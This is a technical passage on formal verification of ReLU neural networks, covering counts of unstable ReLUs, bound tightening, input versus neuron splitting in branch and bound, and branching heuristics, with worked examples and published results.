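| Layer | ReLUs | Interval arithmetic | Improved interval arithmetic | Linear programming |
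|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,136 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Second | 1,568 | 188 | 186 | 185 |
| Third | 100 | 70 | 43 | 32 |

The three methods agree in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact. By the third layer, interval arithmetic gives more than twice as many unstable ReLUs as linear programming. The improved version of interval arithmetic removes most of this excess by tracing the outputs of always-active ReLUs back to earlier layers, so that terms with a shared input can cancel.

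Even with linear-programming bounds, the share of unstable ReLUs rises from 2% in the first layer to 12% in the second and 32% in the third. These bounds can also be loose, although Xiao and colleagues call the counts exact. Some of the ReLUs counted as unstable in the later layers may never switch, so part of the rise could still be an artefact of loose bounds.

Tighter bounds do not always stabilize many ReLUs. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) trained 1,080 networks with two inputs and between one and ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Interval bounds typically grew exponentially with depth. In one network with ten hidden layers, linear programming reduced the bounds in the last layer by a factor of roughly 100. Across all the networks, it cut the average range between bounds by nearly half, but raised the share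 of stable ReLUs by only 5.5 percentage points.

Another of their experiments shows that ranges can narrow without stabilizing any more ReLUs. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function the network computes. Plate and colleagues chose these factors to make the weights as small as possible overall. Interval ranges shrank to 39% of their former width on average, but no more ReLUs became stable, because multiplying $l$ and $u$ by the same positive number cannot change their signs. An input split can stabilize a ReLU because it moves one end of the range towards or past zero.

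### The count for one growing box

As a box grows around a fixed centre, the number of unstable ReLUs rises in steps. Each first-layer ReLU becomes unstable at its own threshold, the width at which its range first crosses zero. The expected-count formula gives a smooth curve because it averages over many such thresholds.

In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) plotted these steps for a network with two inputs and three layers of three ReLUs each. Their box has one corner at $(0.6, 0.6)$ and extends by $\delta$ in both dimensions, so its half-width is $\delta/2$. They computed the bounds with DeepPoly.

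All nine ReLUs are stable until $\delta$ reaches 1. The first to become unstable has the pre-activation $1 - x_1 + x_2$, which ranges from $1 - \delta$ to $1 + \delta$. A second, whose pre-activation ranges from $-2 - \delta$ to $-2 + \delta$, becomes unstable at $\delta = 2$. No others become unstable up to $\delta = 2.5$, where the published calculation ends.

The plot also shows how the number of unstable ReLUs affects DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin between the network's two class scores. The network assigns the input to the class with the higher score. The bound stays at 2.8 while all ReLUs are stable. Each ReLU that becomes unstable makes the bound fall faster as the box widens, by 1 per unit of $\delta$ with one unstable ReLU and by 2.2 with two.

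Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state that in large networks the number of unstable ReLUs rises quickly with $\delta$, and the steps are so close together that the margin appears to follow an exponential curve. They give no counts of unstable ReLUs for these networks, but their measurements of the margin fit the curve $\alpha + \beta e^{\gamma\delta}$ closely.

To choose the size of the next box, their verifier, VeeP, fits the curve's three parameters to the results for earlier boxes and predicts the widest box it can prove in one pass. They tested it on changes to an image's brightness, contrast or colour, which have only a few dimensions. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound, which wasted much of its time on boxes that were too wide to prove.

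### Why a wider radius can come with fewer unstable ReLUs

Most other published counts come from image classifiers, with a box centred on each test image. The radius is the half-width of this box. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two brightness levels out of 255.

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate MNIST control network for each radius, using adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it fail. These networks had 278 unstable ReLUs on average at a radius of 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3. The drop does not contradict the expected-count formula, because the counts come from different networks.

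They also explain why such training should reduce the count. In a purely linear network, changing every input by up to $\epsilon$ can raise the output by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against these changes therefore favours small weights. The expected-count formula contains the same sum, $\sum_j |w_j|$, so a network trained for a wide box tends to have narrower pre-activation ranges at any given box width. On MNIST, this effect seems to have outweighed the wider radius.

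For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the control network for a radius of 2/255 had 360 unstable ReLUs, and the one for 8/255 had 666. The count less than doubled even though the radius was four times as large.

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern for CNN-B, a four-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with bounds from α,β-CROWN. The share of unstable ReLUs was 15.9% at a radius of 2/255 and 37.4% at 8/255, again after separate adversarial training for each radius. The share of test images that α,β-CROWN could verify within 300 seconds fell from 37.4% at 2/255 to 0.3% at 8/255.

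### Training networks to have stable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks specifically to have fewer unstable ReLUs. For each ReLU, they added the following term to the training loss:

$$-\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

If the ReLU is unstable, $l$ and $u$ have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the term is larger. Training then pushes the range towards one side of zero. During training, $l$ and $u$ were computed with interval arithmetic, which never classifies a truly unstable ReLU as stable. The term therefore penalizes every truly unstable ReLU, along with some that are already stable.

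On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, this stability training reduced the average number of unstable ReLUs from 278 to 101. The average time to solve a verification problem fell from 6.4 to 0.5 seconds, and test accuracy fell from 98.9% to 98.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average number fell from 666 to 54, but accuracy dropped from 50.7% to 40.5%. The network may have been less able to separate the classes because fewer ReLUs could switch near each image.

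Simpler changes had already removed most of the unstable ReLUs on MNIST. With adversarial training alone, the network had 1,518. Adding $\ell_1$ regularization, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, reduced this to 505, which is consistent with the expected-count formula. Setting very small weights to zero hardly changed the count. Xiao and colleagues then used linear functions to replace ReLUs that were active on fewer than 10% of the training images or inactive on fewer than 10%. This left 278 unstable ReLUs, the number in the control network.

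Chen and colleagues replaced half of CNN-B's ReLUs with linear functions, choosing ones that were often unstable but mattered little to the output, and then retrained the network. At 2/255, the unstable share fell from 15.9% to 5.4%, and the share of images that α,β-CROWN verified rose from 37.4% to 50.4%, but standard accuracy fell from 80.0% to 74.1%.

In the two-input networks that Plate and colleagues studied, the strongest $\ell_1$ regularization raised the share of stable ReLUs by 38 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered that share by about 20 points and more than tripled the number of linear regions.

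The weakest regularization left the number of linear regions almost unchanged, but raised the share of stable ReLUs by 21 percentage points and cut the average range to about a quarter of its former width. This suggests that most of the newly stable ReLUs had not been creating boundaries between regions, and that the verifier had counted them as unstable only because its bounds were loose.

### Published shares by box width

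The table lists the counts of unstable ReLUs for which the box width is known. The shares for Xiao and colleagues' networks are out of all ReLUs in the original architecture (4,804 for MNIST and 6,244 for CIFAR-10), including those they later replaced with linear functions.

| Network | Inputs | Bounding method | Half-width | Unstable share | Share after stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
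| Nine-ReLU example | 2 | DeepPoly | below 0.5 | 0% | – |
| Nine-ReLU example | 2 | DeepPoly | 0.5 to 1 | 11% | – |
| Nine-ReLU example | 2 | DeepPoly | 1 to 1.25 | 22% | – |
| MNIST control | 784 | Linear programming | 0.1 | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| MNIST control | 784 | Linear programming | 0.2 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| MNIST control | 784 | Linear programming | 0.3 | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 control | 3,072 | Linear programming | 2/255 | 5.8% | 3.8% |
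| CIFAR-10 control | 3,072 | Linear programming | 8/255 | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 3,072 | α,β-CROWN | 2/255 | 15.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 3,072 | α,β-CROWN | 8/255 | 37.4% | – |

Only the first three rows show the same network with increasing box widths. In all the others, the network changes along with the radius, so the differences between rows reflect both box width and training.

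The share of unstable ReLUs can vary as much between networks as it does with the radius. At a radius of 2/255, 5.8% of ReLUs are unstable in one CIFAR-10 classifier and 15.9% in another, although the bounding methods also differ. Chen and colleagues also measured 17.8% and 19.9% in two other CIFAR-10 classifiers at this radius, using the same verifier as for CNN-B.

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) gives ReLU counts for a wider range of networks but does not list the radius beside them. Before verification starts, the paper's program, REDNet, deletes the stable inactive ReLUs and merges the stable active ones in each layer into a smaller group. The reduced network computes the same outputs as the original on the input box. Because it still contains the merged ReLUs, its number of ReLUs is an upper limit on the number of unstable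 ones.

The reduced versions of the 12 image classifiers kept between 2.5% and 65% of the original ReLUs. The largest network shrank from 286,820 ReLUs to 7,207 on average, while one with six layers of 256 ReLUs shrank only from 1,536 to 992. Training probably explains much of the difference. The four networks trained with a method that makes them easier to verify kept between 2.5% and 10%, while the seven trained without any defence kept between 9% and 65%.

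The choice between CROWN and α-CROWN mattered less. For the small network with six layers, the slope adjustments in α-CROWN reduced the remaining ReLUs by 9%, from 992 to 901, but increased the average reduction time from 0.14 to 3.1 seconds. For the ten other networks on which both methods ran, the drop was 3% or less. Zhong and colleagues therefore used CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

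### From a radius to a bisection tree

A box around an image only roughly approximates the boxes that repeated input splits produce. Under the expected-count formula, if all $d$ inputs contribute equally and the verifier always halves the longest side, every $d$ successive splits halve the number of unstable ReLUs. After $k$ splits, the average small box therefore has about $2^{-k/d}$ times as many as the original box. Ten splits leave about a quarter of the unstable ReLUs in a network with five inputs, but about 99% in one with 784.

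The boxes in an actual search may not follow this average, partly because boxes with few unstable ReLUs are usually easier to prove and discard. Those still in the queue probably have more unstable ReLUs than the average box of the same size.

The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on where the boxes are. Stability training moves pre-activations away from zero near the training images, and the published counts come from boxes around similar test images. An ACAS Xu problem can cover a large part of the input range, so many of its boxes may be far from any point where training had this effect. The boxes can also differ in shape. A radius gives every pixel the same half-width, but a verifier that chooses which input to split by the effect on the final bound may split one input many times and never split another.

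None of the studies above reports the number of unstable ReLUs at successive depths of a bisection tree. The most recent study, by Plate and colleagues, kept the input box fixed for each function its networks approximated. Duong and colleagues track which ReLUs become stable during a search, but their subproblems come from neuron splits. A verifier that splits inputs could record the count with little extra computation, since it already computes bounds for every box. The verifier Venus uses the stability ratio to decide when to change split types. The most informative record would follow one network with one bounding method, and would separate the boxes the verifier proved from those it had to split again.

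## What an input split saves in neuron splits

### The worst case and the break-even point

With $U$ unstable ReLUs, there are at most $2^U$ activation patterns, and a verifier that relies only on neuron splits may have to check them all in the worst case. Stabilizing $k$ of the ReLUs divides this limit by $2^k$. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to support any method that tightens pre-activation bounds.

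An input split also has a cost, because it replaces one box with two. If the halves have $U_1$ and $U_2$ unstable ReLUs, the worst-case total falls only when

$$2^{U_1} + 2^{U_2} < 2^U.$$

If each half has $k$ fewer unstable ReLUs than the original box, the new total is $2 \times 2^{U-k}$. This equals the old limit of $2^U$ when $k = 1$ and is half of it when $k = 2$. When both halves lose the same number of unstable ReLUs, the split therefore lowers the limit only if each loses more than one.

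If the two halves lose different numbers of unstable ReLUs, the half that loses fewer contributes most of the total limit. A half that loses none still has $2^U$ possible patterns, so the split cannot lower the limit however many the other half loses. The split lowers the limit exactly when each half loses at least one unstable ReLU and at least one half loses two or more. Losing five in each half divides the limit by 16, whereas losing one in one half and nine in the other only roughly halves it.

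In the four-neuron example, all four ReLUs are unstable on the whole square, so there are at most 16 patterns. Halving the range of $x_1$ leaves two unstable ReLUs in each half, which lowers the limit to $4 + 4 = 8$. Halving the range of $x_2$ instead stabilizes none of them, so the limit rises to $16 + 16 = 32$.

The expected-count formula gives a rough break-even point for larger networks. If five inputs contribute equally, one split of a small box stabilizes about 10% of the unstable ReLUs. Splitting a box with 100 unstable ReLUs would then leave about 90 in each half, which divides the limit by $2^9 = 512$. A box with 10 would lose one in each half and break even. With fewer than 10, the average input split raises the limit. The break-even number rises with the number of inputs.

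### The same count for a neuron split

A neuron split cannot raise the limit on the number of patterns. It fixes the chosen ReLU in both cases, so each case has at most $2^{U-1}$ patterns and the two together have at most $2^U$. This limit falls if the split also stabilizes another ReLU in either case.

Splitting the example on the ReLU of $z_1$ shows how this can happen. The case $z_1 \le 0$ covers only a small triangle in the lower left corner of the square. $z_2$ and $z_4$ are negative throughout this triangle, so only the ReLU of $z_3$ remains unstable, which leaves two patterns. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, the other three ReLUs remain unstable, which leaves eight patterns.

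| Split | Possible patterns in the two parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Halve $x_1$ | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| Halve $x_2$ | 16 + 16 | 32 |
| ReLU of $z_1$ | 2 + 8 | 10 |
| ReLU of $z_2$ | 2 + 8 | 10 |
| ReLU of $z_3$ | 8 + 8 | 16 |
| ReLU of $z_4$ | 4 + 4 | 8 |

The best neuron split, on the ReLU of $z_4$, ties with the best input split because both make the same cut. The worst neuron split leaves the limit at 16, while the worst input split doubles it.

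The figures for neuron splits hold if the verifier computes exact bounds on each part of the square. If it ignored the constraint that each neuron split adds and computed bounds over the whole square, each split would fix only the chosen ReLU, and the total would be 16.

### Why real searches stay far below the limit

Many of the $2^U$ patterns never occur. The four switching lines in the example divide the square into eight regions, so only eight of the 16 patterns occur. Halving $x_1$ leaves four regions in each half, which is the limit. Halving $x_2$ leaves six in each half because the cut passes through four regions. The total then rises from 8 to 12, much less than the limit's rise from 16 to 32.

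A verifier also rarely needs to examine patterns one at a time, because a single bound can rule out every pattern in a subproblem. In a small example network from Duong and colleagues, three ReLUs remain unstable after linear programming stabilizes the fourth. Their verifier, VeriStable, then splits on one of the three. In the inactive case, the lower bound on the margin between the two outputs rises from −0.0942 to 0.0001, just enough to prove the property there, even though two ReLUs are still unstable and four patterns remain possible. In the active case, the bound barely changes, to −0.0941, so the search has to continue.

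How much a split helps therefore depends on which ReLU it fixes. *Learning to Split* illustrates this with the two-ReLU network $f = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where the verifier this time looks for an input with $f \le -0.5$. When the ReLU of $2x_1$ is inactive, $f$ cannot be negative, so the verifier can discard that case immediately. Splitting on the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ also fixes one ReLU, but the verifier can discard neither case.

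Input splits can complete a proof without reducing the number of possible patterns. In the earlier proof that $f$ stays below 1.25, halving the square at $x_1 = 0$ left one unstable ReLU in each half, so the total stayed at four patterns. Halving the right half at $x_2 = 0$ then raised that half's total from two to three. These two cuts completed the proof, although the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ was still unstable in two of the three final boxes.

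Measured searches on ACAS Xu also stay far below the limit. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) report in *Out of the Shadows* that their verifier CORA needed an average of 652 subproblems per problem and a maximum of 36,134. When they turned off a step that shrinks the input box during the search, the average rose to 1,611 and the maximum to 133,438. That maximum is only slightly more than $2^{17}$, although each network has 300 ReLUs. These figures exclude the problems CORA could not solve, but it solved 99.5% of all problems.

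In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN used input splits and needed about 7.2 million subproblems, fewer than $2^{23}$, for the whole ACAS Xu benchmark.

### Tighter relaxations for ReLUs that stay unstable

A narrower box can also help without stabilizing any ReLUs, because it limits the gap $-ul/(u-l)$ between an unstable ReLU and its upper line. For a pre-activation range of a given width, this gap is largest when zero lies exactly in the middle, so that $u = -l$. It is then a quarter of the width, and in general

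$$\frac{-ul}{u-l} \;\le\; \frac{u-l}{4}.$$

The inequality holds because $(u-l)^2 + 4ul = (u+l)^2$, which is never negative. If a ReLU's pre-activation range shrinks to a tenth of its width, the bound on its gap also shrinks to a tenth, even if the ReLU still switches inside the box. The lower line can be further from the ReLU, but with CROWN's choice of slope the distance is at most half the width of the range, so this error also vanishes as the range narrows.

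How much each gap matters depends on the weight of that ReLU in the output. For a network with one hidden layer, suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on $\sum_i c_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the output of ReLU $i$. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* shows that the error of the triangle relaxation is at most

$$\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\frac{-u_i l_i}{u_i - l_i},$$

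where the sum runs over the unstable ReLUs. A ReLU with a negative weight adds nothing, because the upper bound then depends on the lower edges of its triangle, which coincide with the ReLU itself. Such a ReLU can stay unstable without loosening this bound at all. Bunel and colleagues use a quick bound for deeper networks that contains similar terms, with weights that the verifier computes backwards from the output.

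For the four-neuron example, let every weight be 1. The error limit is then the sum of the gaps.

| Box | Unstable ReLUs | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 4 | 4.38 |
| $x_1 \le 0$ | 2 | 1.49 |
| $x_1 \ge 0$ | 2 | 1.49 |
| $x_2 \le 0$ | 4 | 3.81 |
| $x_2 \ge 0$ | 4 | 2.61 |

Halving $x_2$ stabilizes no ReLUs, but it reduces the sum by 13% in one half and 40% in the other. Halving $x_1$ is still much better when all four ReLUs have equal weight. If only $h_3$ had a positive weight, halving $x_2$ would be better, because it reduces the gap of that ReLU to 0.21, while halving $x_1$ reduces it only to 0.56.

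The same formula can be used to choose which neuron to split. Splitting on a ReLU removes its gap, so the best choice for this error limit is the ReLU with the largest term. The later paper *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) also ranks the terms to choose several ReLUs at once, which gives $2^n$ parts for $n$ ReLUs. In the example, the largest term belongs to $z_4$, with a gap of 1.5. Removing it leaves a sum of 2.88, if the other bounds stay the same. Making the same cut as an input split leaves a sum of only 1.49, because the verifier recalculates all the ranges on the smaller boxes.

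This ranking minimizes a limit on the error, but the actual error can be much smaller because the gaps need not all occur at the same input. On the whole square, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 9.75 for $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4$. The true maximum is 8.75, so the error is 1, less than a quarter of the limit.

Bunel and colleagues tested how much recalculating the hidden neurons' ranges tightens the bound on a network's output. They repeatedly shrank a box around the point where the output was lowest, and computed a lower bound on the output each time. The bounds were tighter when they recalculated the ranges than when they changed only the input limits. The difference was larger for a deep ACAS Xu network than for a shallower collision-detection network.

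### Choosing a dimension to improve the output bound

A verifier has to choose which input dimension to split before it has computed the new bounds. It can pick the dimension expected to stabilize the most ReLUs, or the one expected to raise the lower bound on $F$ the most. The simplest rule, halving the longest side of the box, does neither directly. It takes almost no compute, but as Akinwande and colleagues point out, it ignores how the network depends on each input.

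Bunel and colleagues proposed a "smart branching" rule, called BaBSB, as a replacement for the longest-side rule in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017). It tests every possible cut:

1. Halve the box along one dimension.
2. Compute a quick lower bound on $F$ in each half, using Wong and Kolter's method.
3. Record the lower of the two bounds, and repeat for the other dimensions.
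4. Make the cut for which this recorded bound is highest.

Judging a cut by its worse half makes sense because the verifier must prove the property in both halves. This takes two bound calculations per input dimension, or 10 for an ACAS Xu network.

In the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues, smart branching is the earlier rule that scores each dimension by $|a_j|$ times its side length. It needs no extra bound calculations, because bound propagation has already produced the linear lower bound on $F$ that contains $a_j$. If this linear bound stayed the same, halving dimension $j$ would raise the bound's minimum by $|a_j| r_j$ in one half and leave it unchanged in the other. The score therefore measures only the gain in the better half and leaves out any gain from recalculating the relaxation, including the effect of ReLUs that the cut stabilizes. This may be one reason why Li and colleagues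 caution that smart branching does not always beat the longest-side rule.

The two versions can give different results even on a tiny network. Suppose we want to prove $z_5 > 0$, where $z_5 = h_1 - h_4 + 1$ as before. CROWN's lower bound on $z_5$ over the whole square is $0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1$.

| Cut | α,β-CROWN score | Wong and Kolter's bounds on the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Halve $x_1$ | 1 | 0.06 and 0.5 |
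| Halve $x_2$ | 2 | −0.25 and 0.55 |

The α,β-CROWN score selects $x_2$, but splitting $x_2$ leaves one half unproved. BaBSB selects $x_1$, and both halves then have positive bounds, so one split completes the proof. Splitting $x_1$ works better because it stabilizes the ReLU of $z_4$ in both halves and that of $z_1$ in one, which the α,β-CROWN score does not measure. In this example, the split that stabilizes the most ReLUs also gives the best output bound.

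Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSB on 188 ACAS Xu properties. It solved 98.4% of them within an hour each, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Part of this difference may come from BaBSB's faster linear-programming solver. Bunel and colleagues' own longest-side verifier is a fairer comparison because it differs from BaBSB only in how it chooses the dimension to split. They attribute a significant part of BaBSB's advantage to this choice.

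The longest-side verifier performed about the same as one that split the first unstable ReLU it found. On these small networks, choosing a good input to cut seems to have mattered more than choosing between input and neuron splits. Recalculating the hidden bounds also helped considerably. The verifier that split the first unstable ReLU far outperformed Planet, an older verifier that used the same splitting rule and relaxation but didn't recalculate these bounds.

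### Choosing a dimension to stabilize ReLUs

In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Vicenç Rubies-Royo and colleagues developed a rule for choosing input splits based on the ReLUs themselves. They argue that the looseness comes from relaxed ReLUs, so a good split should tighten the bounds on those ReLUs. A shadow price, a term from economics, is the rate at which the best achievable value changes as a constraint loosens or tightens. Here, the constraints include the sides of the input box, and the values are the bounds on each neuron.

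The method works as follows:

1. Solve two linear programs for each hidden neuron to find its bounds $l$ and $u$. The solver also returns the shadow prices.
2. Use them to calculate how fast each $l$ and $u$ would change if one side of the box moved. In deeper layers, this calculation includes the effect of earlier neurons' bounds on the relaxation.
3. For each possible cut, multiply these rates by the distance from the side to the centre of the box. This gives estimated new bounds $l'$ and $u'$ for every neuron.
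4. Make the cut with the smallest total

$$L = -\sum \max(0, u')\,\min(0, l').$$

A ReLU adds nothing to $L$ if it is stable under the estimated bounds. Otherwise it adds $u'|l'|$, which is small if the ReLU's input range barely crosses zero. A cut therefore scores better if it stabilizes ReLUs or brings them close to stability.

For first-layer neurons, the estimated bounds are exact. In the four-neuron example, $L$ is 24.1 on the whole square. Halving $x_1$ reduces it to 5.0 on each half, while halving $x_2$ gives 19.8 on one half and 13.8 on the other. The method would choose $x_1$, in agreement with the pattern count.

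Unlike smart branching, $L$ does not weight ReLUs by their effect on the output, so a ReLU that the property hardly depends on can count as much as one that causes most of the error.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their method with an older rule that uses gradients. For each input, that rule calculates an upper limit on how steeply any output can change, multiplies it by the length of the box's side in that dimension, and halves the box along the dimension with the largest product. They object that the limit may be very loose, and that the network may be this steep only in a tiny part of the box.

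The table gives their results on the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, with a time limit of three hours per network. The time ratio is the time with shadow prices divided by the time with the gradient rule.

| Property | Networks | Subproblems, gradient rule | Subproblems, shadow prices | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
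| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timed out) | 1,210 | below 0.68 |
| 7 | 1 | over 1,269 (timed out) | over 983 (timed out) | – |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

The shadow-price method was faster on eight of the ten properties. The largest saving was on property 3, which rules out "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. On that property, the method needed 65% fewer subproblems and 64% less time. There was little room for improvement on property 4, because both rules needed only about two subproblems per network.

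Property 2 is false for the networks in the table, so the verifier was searching for a counterexample. The gradient rule timed out on four of the 34 networks tested, and the shadow-price method timed out on two. Rubies-Royo and colleagues suggest that their cuts lead the search towards boxes where every ReLU is stable. The bounds are exact on such a box, so the verifier can settle the property immediately.

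Property 8 is also false, but the shadow-price method needed more than twice as many subproblems on it. The property covers only one network, and the search stops at the first counterexample, so the result may depend heavily on which boxes the verifier examines first.

These results show that estimating the bounds on ReLUs can work better than using gradients alone. The comparison did not include BaBSB, so it leaves open whether stabilizing ReLUs is a better aim than improving the output bound. The method also requires solving linear programs for the hidden neurons, 600 per box if all 300 ReLUs need both bounds. Once these programs are solved, getting the shadow prices takes almost no extra computation, but a verifier that uses only bound propagation does not solve linear programs.

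Koller and colleagues use CORA to estimate, at each step, how strongly each input dimension and each unstable ReLU affects the size of the computed output set, and they choose the next input or neuron split from these estimates. They argue that the network's gradient is a poor guide because it does not measure how much a split would tighten the bounds. Under their rule, an input split that stabilizes no ReLUs can still rank above a neuron split if it is likely to shrink the output set more.

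## When narrowing the box fixes few ReLUs

Halving a box can leave most of its ReLUs unstable, even if the verifier splits the best dimension. This happens when the ReLUs' switching surfaces run diagonally to the sides of the box, or when the box has so many dimensions that no single cut does much to tighten the bounds on their inputs.

### A ReLU that switches along the diagonal

Hjort and Rezine illustrate the diagonal case with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs:

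$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x), \qquad 0 \le x, y \le 1.$$

The first ReLU is always active because $x$ is never negative. The second switches along the line $y = x$, which joins two opposite corners of the square.

On the whole square, $y - x$ ranges from −1 to 1. Halving $x$ narrows this to −0.5 to 1 in the left half and −1 to 0.5 in the right, so the ReLU stays unstable in both. Halving $y$ as well produces four smaller squares. The ReLU is stable in the two off the diagonal, but in the other two $y - x$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so it remains unstable. Each further round of halving repeats this pattern on a smaller scale. After $k$ rounds there are $4^k$ boxes of side $2^{-k}$, and the ReLU is unstable in the $2^k$ boxes along the diagonal. The unstable share halves with every round, as the expected-count formula predicts, but the number of boxes with an unstable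 ReLU doubles.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1. This is true but leaves no margin, because the output equals 1 whenever either input does. Take a box that contains the corner $(1, 1)$, with width $p$ in $x$ and $q$ in $y$. There, $y - x$ ranges from $-q$ to $p$, and the upper line of the relaxation gives

$$x + \frac{p\,(y - x + q)}{p + q} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{pq}{p + q}.$$

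The right-hand side is the bound's exact maximum, which it reaches at the corner. The excess over 1 is the relaxation gap $-ul/(u-l)$, which is positive however small $p$ and $q$ are. Some box always contains the corner, so no sequence of axis-parallel cuts can prove the property. Adjusting the lower slopes does not help, because this bound uses only the upper line.

Hjort and Rezine work through the case where the verifier halves $x$'s interval $n$ times while $y$ ranges from $a$ to 1. The excess is then $(1-a)/((1-a)2^n + 1)$. Their published formula has 1 instead of $1-a$ in the numerator, which makes the bound slightly too high when $a > 0$ but does not affect their conclusion.

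| Rounds of halving | Boxes | Boxes where the ReLU is unstable | Upper bound in the corner box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 1.031 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 64 | 1.008 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1.0005 |

The same cuts succeed when the bound has a little slack. To prove that the output stays below 1.01, the verifier only needs a corner box of side 1/64. It can discard most of the square early, so it does not need the full grid of 4,096 boxes. If it always halves the longest side of an unproved box, starting with $x$, it finishes after 17 splits with 18 boxes. Halving the slack to 0.005 adds three more splits.

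So little splitting is enough here because the property is tight only near one corner of the diagonal. Suppose instead that a later layer subtracts a second, identical copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ from the first. The result is zero everywhere, but a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately can only bound it by $h/2$ on a diagonal box of side $h$, even with the best lower slope. To prove that the result stays below 0.01, the verifier has to cut the whole diagonal into 64 boxes, and the number of boxes doubles each time the margin halves.

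One neuron split proves the exact bound on $\max(x, y)$. If $y - x \ge 0$, the output is $x + (y - x) = y$, which is at most 1. If $y - x \le 0$, the output is $x$, which is also at most 1. In the example with two copies, splitting on one copy stabilizes both if the verifier uses the new constraint when it bounds the other.

Diagonal switching lines also occur in trained networks. *PREMAP* uses a small network that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots, one in each quarter of a square. The borders between the lots are parallel to the axes, but one of the network's ReLUs switches along the line $x_2 = -0.99x_1 + 0.97$, which is almost exactly diagonal.

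### Cutting along a neuron's own bounds

DCut, Hjort and Rezine's verifier, makes a chosen ReLU stable by cutting the input space at an angle. For $\max(x, y)$, it replaces the two inputs with new coordinates:

$$x' = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt2}, \qquad y' = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt2}.$$

The ReLU now switches at $x' = 0$, so a cut there is parallel to one of the new axes. DCut adds the change of coordinates to the network as an extra linear layer before the original inputs, so it can use ordinary bound propagation on a box in the new coordinates.

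This tilted box is larger than the region it has to cover. The part of the square where the ReLU is active is a triangle with area 0.5. The smallest box around it in the new coordinates has $x'$ between 0 and $\sqrt2/2$ and $y'$ between 0 and $\sqrt2$, so its area is 1, the same as the original square's. The output on this part is $y = (x' + y')/\sqrt2$, and the tilted box only gives an upper bound of 1.5, which is no better than the bound before the cut.

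DCut therefore runs bound propagation again in the original coordinates, using the stored bounds. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is known to be active from the first analysis, and the cut makes $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ active, so the output simplifies to $y$, whose original upper bound is 1. This completes the proof for the active case, and the inactive case works the same way.

For a ReLU in a deeper layer, the switching surface can bend, so DCut uses the linear lower and upper functions that bound propagation gives for its pre-activation. These can lead to three subproblems:

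1. Where the lower function is at least zero, the ReLU is active.
2. Where the upper function is at most zero, the ReLU is inactive.
3. Where the lower function is at most zero and the upper function at least zero, the ReLU remains undecided.

In the four-neuron example, CROWN gives the second-layer neuron $z_5$ the lower function $0.5x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and the upper function $1.5x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 3.25$ on the whole square. The upper function is positive everywhere on the square, so it doesn't prove the ReLU inactive anywhere. The lower function is negative only in a small triangle at the lower left, which covers 1/16 of the square. Cutting along the line where the lower function is zero proves the ReLU active on the other 15/16, whereas halving the range of $x_1$ and rerunning CROWN left it undecided on half of the square.

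DCut uses a linear-programming solver to check whether each part is empty and to find its limits in the new coordinates. The linear programs are small because they contain only the input variables and the cuts made so far. For ACAS Xu, each program has five variables, regardless of how many ReLUs the network has.

DCut chooses a ReLU by working backwards from the output and scoring each unstable ReLU by its bounds and weights. It guarantees stability only for the chosen ReLU, and only outside the undecided part. Hjort and Rezine note that the search may never finish, depending on how good the bounds are and which ReLUs DCut chooses.

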